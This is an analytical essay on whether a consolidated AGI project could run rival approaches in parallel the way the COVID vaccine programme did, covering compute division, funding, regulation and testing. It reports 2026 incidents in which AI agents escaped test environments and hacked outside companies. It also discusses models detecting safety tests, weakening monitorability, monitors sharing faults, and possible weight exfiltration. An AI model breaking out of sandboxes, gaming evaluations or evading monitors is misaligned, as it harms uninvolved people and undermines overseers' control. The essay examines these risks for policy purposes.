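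The difference in the last row makes early investment safer for AI than for vaccines. When Sanofi's first formulation failed, any doses of it became useless. If a model fails, its developer can usually run another one on the same chips. A project could therefore build data centres before it knew which training method would succeed, and risk much less than a vaccine maker does by making doses before trials finish. Some risk remains because a new method might need different hardware or far less of it.

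Using AI models in research makes it harder for parallel teams to serve as backups for one another. A capable model can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas Moderna's vaccine did not help Moderna design the next one faster. A team that gets ahead may therefore pull further ahead, until slower teams are poor substitutes for it. A project could share its best model among all the teams, but they would then inherit any hidden fault in that model.

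A second success would also be useful for different reasons in AI than it was in vaccines. In early 2021 a second vaccine was useful because no company could make enough doses. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so a second successful model adds nothing to supply if the number of chips stays the same. It would have to be useful for doing some tasks better or for checking the first model. Plan A includes such checks, by having AI systems from different companies and countries monitor each other's work.

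### Prior research: one recipe or several

The vaccine programme could spread its money over three platforms because each was nearly ready for large trials. The leading AI laboratories, by contrast, largely use the same method. They train a large neural network to predict text, then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Their data, engineering and safety methods differ, but their models are more like rival mRNA vaccines than vaccines on different platforms.

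OpenAI's proposal for measuring progress across the industry would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This makes sense as a common measure only if all the companies' models learn to predict text. Laye observes that nearly all the leading research teams also trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Staff who move between companies take their methods with them.

Merging several AI companies that use the same recipe would not create a portfolio of platforms, even if the new project kept every team. The shared recipe may be the best one available, and the success of large neural networks is good evidence that it is. Most of the vaccine developers shared a spike design because it was the best available.

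Ideas for very different kinds of AI are far less mature. In Plan A's best outcome, present systems are replaced by a more mathematical kind that researchers could prove to be safe. Plan A predicts that this would take years of work by huge numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human researchers. A project that started today could pay for early research, but it would have no candidate to scale up.

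Safety designs are more varied. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions Superalignment, which includes using AI to help supervise more capable AI, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. She recommends a separate team for each agenda because it is unclear "which, if any, will yield results". That uncertainty is a good reason to try several at once, but they might all fail, as every HIV vaccine has so far.

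So the condition is only partly met. Research on one way of building powerful AI is mature, but a portfolio needs at least two, and no method for controlling superintelligence is mature.

### The value of speed

In 2020 almost everyone wanted a safe vaccine as soon as possible. By January 2021 COVID-19 was killing 300,000 people a month, so the benefit of speed was obvious and economists could estimate it. People who work on AGI, however, disagree about whether they want it sooner.

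Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He nevertheless calls for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up.

Two months later, Anthropic acted on this. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. At the economists' estimate of $4.3 billion a day, a six-week delay to vaccination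 would have cost the United States about $180 billion. The FDA also accepted a delay for safety when it required two months of follow-up, but it knew how long side effects usually take to appear.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of restraint in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair unless someone outside the companies sets the limits and can enforce them.

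*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AGI first. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China.

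Even Plan A, which would put off superintelligence until about 2040, treats delay as risky. An agreement between the two powers could collapse after a decade or two, as arms control treaties have. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a government could use for a secret project. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous systems cheaper to train. These risks are reasons not to wait indefinitely, but they don't make each month matter as much as it did in the pandemic.

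A rough calculation shows how easily the answer changes. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay costs 500,000 lives. But suppose that AGI might also kill everyone, and that a month of extra safety work lowers this risk by 0.006 percentage points. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected number of lives saved is

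0.00006 × 8.2 billion = 492,000,

which almost cancels the loss. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a month's delay does good or harm. For vaccines, the benefit of speed was so large that even a tenfold error would not have changed the decision.

The disagreement affects the case for parallel work. Scherer's air force paid extra to build several prototypes at once because it wanted its aircraft sooner. If extra time is harmless or even welcome, an AGI project could try its approaches one at a time and give each one all its computing power. The Intelsat-style plan's author expects its larger training runs to bring AGI sooner, and accepts that drawback in exchange for more control over development.

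Leaders of an AGI project who fear losing to China may have to pursue several approaches in parallel, even if they would prefer to take their time.

### Dividing one supply of computing power

Each vaccine company brought its own staff and resources, so adding Novavax to the portfolio did not take laboratories away from Moderna. In a consolidated AGI effort, every team would draw on the same pool of chips, so adding a team would leave fewer for the others. If members also banned frontier training elsewhere, as the Intelsat-style plan requires, no outside team could pursue the approaches that the project lacked the chips to try.

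How far a split sets each team back depends on how fast computing power is growing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that a project's total computing power grows at the same rate and that it divides this equally between five approaches. Each has a fifth of the total, and the time it needs to reach the level an undivided project has now is

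ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.8 years.

The table applies the same formula to other ways of dividing the budget. The last two rows describe a project that runs five small trials, each on 1% of its computing power, and uses the remaining 95% for one main approach.

| Use of the computing power | Share of the total | Time behind an undivided project |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal approaches | 50% | 0.8 years |
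| Each of three equal approaches | 33% | 1.2 years |
| Each of five equal approaches | 20% | 1.8 years |
| Main approach alongside five small trials | 95% | About 20 days |
| Each small trial | 1% | 5 years |

The small trials barely delay the main approach, and they roughly follow Nelson's advice to compare rival designs while they are still cheap. But each trial would have only as much computing power as the whole project had five years earlier, and a method that works at that scale might fail at full size.

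These figures measure computing power rather than progress. Teams could share discoveries, which would reduce the delay in progress, and a better algorithm might let a small team overtake a large one. The delay also depends on how fast computing power grows. A five-way split would cause a delay of 1.2 years if computing power grew fourfold a year, and 4 years if it grew 1.5-fold.

The cost of parallel approaches is also relative to an undivided project, which doesn't exist yet. Suppose that five equal companies merge into a project that runs five equal approaches. Each team then has the same computing power as one of the old companies, and the project gives up only what it could have gained by concentrating its resources. If the project also had ten times as much computing power as any one company, as in the more ambitious version of the Intelsat-style plan, it could run three approaches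 and give each one more than three times what a company would have had.

Many supporters of consolidation would instead use the extra computing power to gain time for alignment research. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes strategies in which the United States, or a leading company, builds a lead and then uses it for this research. One of these strategies calls for a lead of at least a year. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A project that divided its computing power equally among five teams might therefore have no lead left to use. Dividing it between two teams would shorten the lead by about nine months.

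Researchers are harder to divide between approaches than chips are. A merged project could keep the staff it inherited from several companies in separate teams, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for alignment research. But if one approach pulled ahead, the best researchers would want to work on it, and managers would have good reasons to let them. In the vaccine programme, Sanofi's scientists could not simply move to Moderna when their own candidate fell behind.

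### Who would pay

The first vaccine awards came to about $12.8 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is about 58 times the vaccine awards. Much of this spending is on capacity to serve customers rather than to train new models, but vaccine factories were also there to serve customers.

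In 2020 the US government paid for vaccine manufacturing capacity because the companies had little reason to build it before their trials ended. AI companies already build enormous data centres before they know what their next models can do. They have paying customers and expect many more, so they don't need a government to guarantee demand. Public money for ordinary data centres would mostly pay for construction that was going to happen anyway.

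A single AGI project would need far more money than the vaccine programme did. In 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with $24 billion in today's dollars for the whole Manhattan Project. Forethought's 2026 plan estimates from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $520 billion for one such run, or 40 times the first vaccine awards. The plan acknowledges that investing even $1 trillion in a single project might be politically difficult.

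At those prices, the case for funding a second full-scale approach as insurance is much weaker. The less successful vaccines cost $5 billion to $7 billion, against an estimated benefit of $390 billion from early capacity. A second full-size training run on a different method could cost more than $390 billion. It might still be worthwhile if AGI were valuable enough and the second method much improved the odds of a safe result, but a planner would need far better evidence for both than the vaccine programme needed to fund Novavax or Sanofi.

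A government has powers that private investors lack. Forethought suggests that a government could promise to buy chips years ahead, commission power plants and waive planning restrictions. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct scarce computing power to a national project, though lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. A single AGI project with the priority that vaccine makers had under that act could leave every other developer without enough chips, which would amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere.

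Public money would make the most difference to work that customers don't pay for, such as unpopular alignment research or experiments on dangerous models. Even these experiments become expensive if they have to be run at close to the scale of the largest models. A trial costing one per cent of a $1 trillion training run would cost $10 billion, so by 2030 a sum equal to the first vaccine awards would pay for little more than one such trial. The government could fund more trials with the same money if it started earlier, while the largest runs still cost less.

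## 2025 and 2026: whether AI approaches could be tested and dropped as vaccines were

A consolidated AGI effort that could afford several approaches would still have to find out which worked. Operation Warp Speed could do this because phase 3 trials showed clearly within months whether a vaccine worked, and the FDA judged the results. It also helped that the candidates' failures were partly independent and that the program could drop candidates at limited cost. These conditions, the last three of the seven, are harder to meet for AI.

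### What could serve as a phase 3 trial

For some abilities, AI developers already have tests almost as clear as a vaccine trial. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Success is easy to check, since the new program must do what the old one did, and the agent's performance can be compared with the time a person would need. Many cybersecurity tests are just as clear, because the model passes only if it retrieves a hidden piece of data.

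These tests measure what a model can do. A project choosing between approaches to AGI would also need to know whether a model will act against its operators' wishes when it has the chance, and researchers have no agreed endpoint for that. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet settled how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to score well on them.

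Suppose researchers agreed to count attempts to get round a security restriction. If a model makes none in *n* independent test runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million runs without an attempt. That is feasible because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, so an AI trial could easily be larger than any vaccine trial. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of its models' activity) for signs of internet access, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

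But the result would hold only for situations like those in the test. An earlier Anthropic search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a very different result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which tested one model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The two figures come from different tests and count different things, so neither is a general rate of misconduct. A vaccine's measured efficacy also varied with place and variant, but by much less.

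An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a virus infects trial volunteers just as it infects anyone else. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, and the institute found that models often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has admitted something similar about its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by removing inconsistencies in the simulated data, but even 3 million clean runs would be poor evidence if the model had recognised most of them as tests.

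Tests of ability have a different weakness. When every new model gets nearly full marks, the scores no longer show how much better one is than another. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. By then its models were scoring at or near the maximum on most of its tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

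The two sides came closer in October, on a different risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. A vaccine monitoring board would be in a similar position if it called a vaccine safe because the dose was too small to do much. The reassurance lasts only while the models' capabilities stay limited, and an AGI project aims to increase them.

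Comparison groups are also rare in AI safety testing. The nearest AI equivalent to the vaccine programme's harmonised trials came in early 2026, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

A consolidated project could compare safety methods better than separate companies could. It could train copies of one model with different methods and give every copy the same tests, scored by people who did not know which copy they were judging. This would be a cleaner comparison than any in the vaccine programme, which did not randomly assign volunteers between rival vaccines. Researchers would learn which method scored best on the chosen tests, but not how well those scores predict behaviour outside them.

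### Who would judge the results

In June 2020, the FDA published the minimum efficacy it would accept for a vaccine, and anyone with Pfizer's case counts could work out whether its vaccine had met it. Thresholds for AI risk are mostly stated in words. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults.

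Assessments of AI risk rely on judgement, and informed people can disagree about them after looking at the same evidence, whereas a vaccine trial could settle the equivalent question by counting cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

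METR's access has varied. The October review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. For a deeper assessment in November, METR saw extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The FDA also keeps companies' trade secrets confidential, but it can act on what its reviewers have seen and refuse a licence without the company's permission.

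In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The worry about social ties is also reasonable, but METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic would not have wanted, though it has no power to stop a model.

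Governments are starting to acquire powers to test and restrict AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

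European law still has a gap at the stage that matters most to an AGI project. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts testing at that stage outside the law. A vaccine maker needs a regulator's approval before it injects the first trial volunteer, but an AI developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval before it trains a model.

The United States had no comparable federal law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of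 its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic had also drafted a bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would have been clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

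All these bills assume that the regulator and the developer are separate, but in a government AGI project, the government would be both. The FDA had a milder version of this problem in 2020, because it belonged to the department that was paying for the vaccines. But private companies owned the vaccines, and outside experts discussed each one in public. A national project would own every approach and employ many of the people who understood them, and it would probably keep its results secret.

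Hastings-Woodhouse suggests other internal checks alongside the board of experts, whose authority would come from Congress. One team would estimate the risks and a separate team would manage them. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. Forethought is sceptical of internal checks in general, because they would be policies that leaders could reverse. Hastings-Woodhouse's checks would probably catch honest mistakes, but they would be less reliable against leaders determined to continue, especially if Congress agreed with them.

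An international AGI project might be better overseen if its members gave one another's agencies the right to inspect it and object. When foreign regulators found Emergent's restarted vaccine plant still below standard, they had less reason to excuse it because their governments had not hired the company. An agency would be a weaker judge if its own government expected to profit from the project.

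### What rival approaches have in common

The vaccine candidates shared a target, the spike protein, and rival AI approaches could easily share more than that.

| What the approaches may share | How it could defeat several of them |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A limit or flaw in one design of neural network affects every model built on it |
| Training data | Models that learn from the same text pick up the same errors, and the same descriptions of safety tests |
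| Reward methods | If graders reward answers that merely look good, every model learns to satisfy the grader |
| Evaluators | A blind spot in a common test lets every approach pass |
| Security | One break-in at a shared data centre exposes every team's model |
| Leadership | One mistaken deadline or budget decision affects every team |

Separate companies already share much of the first three items in the table. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes an industry that keeps scaling up single models built on the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all leading systems. Developers do this because performance improves predictably with size, data and computing power. They also compete on the same benchmarks, and a high score attracts investors, staff and customers, so a company that tries something different risks money and reputation. Consolidation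 would make them share the last three items as well, unless the project deliberately kept those separate.

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that separate companies can fail in similar ways. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI entered outside systems without permission. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had done the same during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These companies compete with each other and write their own code. The shared cause may be how they train models, or it may only be that the industry carelessly connected its tests to the internet, which would be much easier to fix.

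All four of Anthropic's own incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One partner's error therefore affected several models, much as contamination at one factory affected two vaccines.

Evaluators could also become a shared weakness. According to AISI, developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. If both have the same fault, the monitor may accept behaviour that it should have flagged. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its argument about misalignment. Such a review can be useful, but it is not independent, because it comes from Claude, the family of models that the report assesses.

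The model that Ahuja and colleagues built for vaccines can show how much a shared weakness matters. In the earlier example, with two candidates on each of three platforms, the chance of at least one success was 0.827 before allowing for problems that would defeat all vaccines at once, and 0.74 after multiplying by 0.9 to allow for them. Suppose that for AI the factor common to all approaches is 0.5. The chance of at least one success becomes

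0.5 × 0.827 = 0.41.

The probability falls from 74% to 41%, and adding more approaches cannot raise it above 50%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody knows the right figure for AI and the other probabilities describe vaccines.

The portfolio still helps in this example. A single candidate on the viral-vector platform would have a 16% chance of success, so the six together have about two and a half times the chance, the same ratio as before. But the best use of extra money changes. Adding two candidates on a fourth platform raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, while raising the common factor from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 8. If rival approaches depend on the same tests and security, improving those may help more than funding another approach.

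### Discarding a system that can act

Unwanted vaccine doses cost little to destroy, and deleting a model would cost even less, as long as the developer had the only copy and the model had not yet done any harm.

Theft removes the first safeguard, because someone who has copied a model's weights can keep running it after its developer has judged it a failure and deleted the original. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the danger starts before release, since a thief could take the weights of a model that only the developer's staff were using. A sufficiently powerful model might also copy its weights out of the company's computers before its training was complete. The project would then lose control of the model before running the test meant to decide whether to keep it.

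The second safeguard failed several times in 2026, mostly on a small scale. Besides the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) gives METR's account of the attack and of similar patterns across the industry. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May, the attacks on other companies to July, and the company's first public explanation to the end of that month. They are campaigning against superhuman AI and their wording reflects that, but their timeline suggests that OpenAI had a problem for about two months before the public heard of it.

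In these cases the test itself caused the harm. Volunteers in a vaccine trial consent to the risk, and a bad vaccine mainly endangers them, but the people and companies affected by the AI tests had not consented.

So far, developers have been able to stop the systems and limit the damage. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. According to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that a central system could now halt a job's output within 35 seconds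 of an order. This suggests that developers can still discard today's models with tolerable losses.

A fast halt helps only after someone has noticed the problem. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR. A model capable enough to hide what it had done would be even harder to catch.

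If failed systems can do harm, every additional system adds risk. Forethought notes that some ways of breaking into developers' computers increase with the number of projects, because each project has its own security systems and may have its own models to protect. A consolidated effort that trained five full-scale models in separate, well-isolated teams would lose some of the security it gained by merging. If the teams shared one security system instead, a single failure could expose all five models.

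Suppose that each full-scale system has a 2% chance of causing serious harm before its developers judge it a failure. One system carries a 2% risk. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five does harm is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096,

or nearly 10%. If the same hidden fault would cause the harm in every system, the chance stays at 2%, though all five would then fail together. Independence therefore has the opposite effect to the one it had in the vaccine portfolio. The government needed only one good vaccine, so it gained when candidates failed for different reasons. With dangerous systems, one bad failure may be enough. The 2% is invented, but a planner would have to weigh some such figure against the benefit of another approach. For vaccines the planner mostly had to weigh money.

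### Ways to restore the missing conditions

One reply is to compare approaches while they are small, as Nelson advised. Small models can do less damage, so a project could drop most of its ideas with limited losses, which restores the seventh condition. They are also cheap enough to train in matched groups, which provides the comparison group that the fifth condition requires.

Small models may not resemble large ones, which is a weakness of testing on them. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Early vaccine trials had a similar problem in 2020, when nearly every candidate looked promising in monkeys.

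A project could reduce the risk by scaling up in steps and testing at each one, as Moderna's phase 1 trial started the highest dose only after the lower ones had raised no safety concerns. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's rules required new tests whenever effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) had doubled. The threshold was a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Testing at every doubling would give six intermediate checks between a trial at 1% of full size and the full-sized run, compared with three under the fourfold rule and two under the sixfold rule. More checks would take more time, but a project could stop at any of them.

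Another reply is to keep rival teams and give the decision to an outside judge, as the fifth condition requires. If the teams also use different data, tests and security, this partly restores the sixth condition. Rival teams would have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, whereas a single team might prefer not to find faults in its own. They would also have a reason to hide their own faults, so the judge would need direct access to the models and training records.

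Cotra thinks third parties should mainly produce evidence, not just verify companies' claims, because those claims are currently too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists with no financial stake could join the debate, and everyone could judge the evaluators' work. This would be very difficult in a secret national project. The government could admit outside scientists with security clearances, but they would be few, and it could withdraw their access. Stronger measures to keep secrets from China would also make it harder for outsiders to check the project's work.

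A project could instead run safety methods in parallel and limit frontier training. It would train only one large model at a time, or stay below an agreed level of capability, and have several teams work on controlling that model. With fewer dangerous systems, the loss from a failed method would be easier to contain, so this reply helps most with the seventh condition. It also uses an advantage AI has over vaccines, which is that developers can often apply several safety methods to the same model, whereas doctors did not give a patient all six vaccines at once.

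The benefit depends on whether the methods fail separately. Suppose that each of three methods misses 20% of a model's dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. Now add a 10% chance that some common weakness defeats all three. The figure becomes

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.008) = 0.107,

or almost 11%. Such a weakness is easy to imagine. If every method relied on reading the model's written reasoning, and the model stopped revealing its plans there, they would all fail together. AISI's finding that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor makes this a practical concern. Parallel safety work therefore restores the sixth condition only if the methods use different kinds of evidence, and even then they all depend on the same underlying model.

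Limiting frontier training also carries a risk. If no method could control the one large model, the project would have no other kind of AI ready. People who expect present-day systems to be controllable with enough work will accept that risk more readily than those who think a different design is needed.

### The pressure to keep a favourite

All these remedies require somebody to stop funding an approach that looks promising but isn't safe. Operation Warp Speed offers limited reassurance, because the government supported Sanofi's vaccine through a second attempt, and companies or regulators ended most of the candidates that were dropped. An AGI project's leaders would find stopping harder, because they might already have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the favoured method and promised the president a lead over China.

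A project can also abandon the right alternative too soon. In Singer and Garzino Demo's example, excess acid and bacterial infection competed for decades as explanations for stomach ulcers, until an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on the bacterial explanation nearly disappeared, but a few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published strong evidence for it. According to the research that Singer and Garzino Demo review, closely connected groups that use the same methods are especially prone to settling too early. They are arguing for diverse teams of AI agents and choose examples that support diversity, so the history doesn't show how often dissenters are right. But a project that banned frontier training elsewhere would make it much harder for dissenters to continue outside it.

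The vaccine companies decided before their trials how many cases would trigger an analysis, and the FDA announced its minimum efficacy requirement before anyone had results. An AGI project could likewise write down in advance what evidence would end an approach, and let people who do not work on that approach decide whether that evidence has appeared. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring staff to report a worrying capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause, which leaves time to argue about the evidence. She also wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to start an emergency pause.

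Leaders could protect the alternatives by reserving a fixed share of computing power for them. Five small trials on 5% of the computing power would delay the main approach by only about 20 days, so leaders could promise that share for several years, whatever the main approach's results. They might still ignore what the small teams found, but the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could make them take the findings into account by refusing to approve the next training run.
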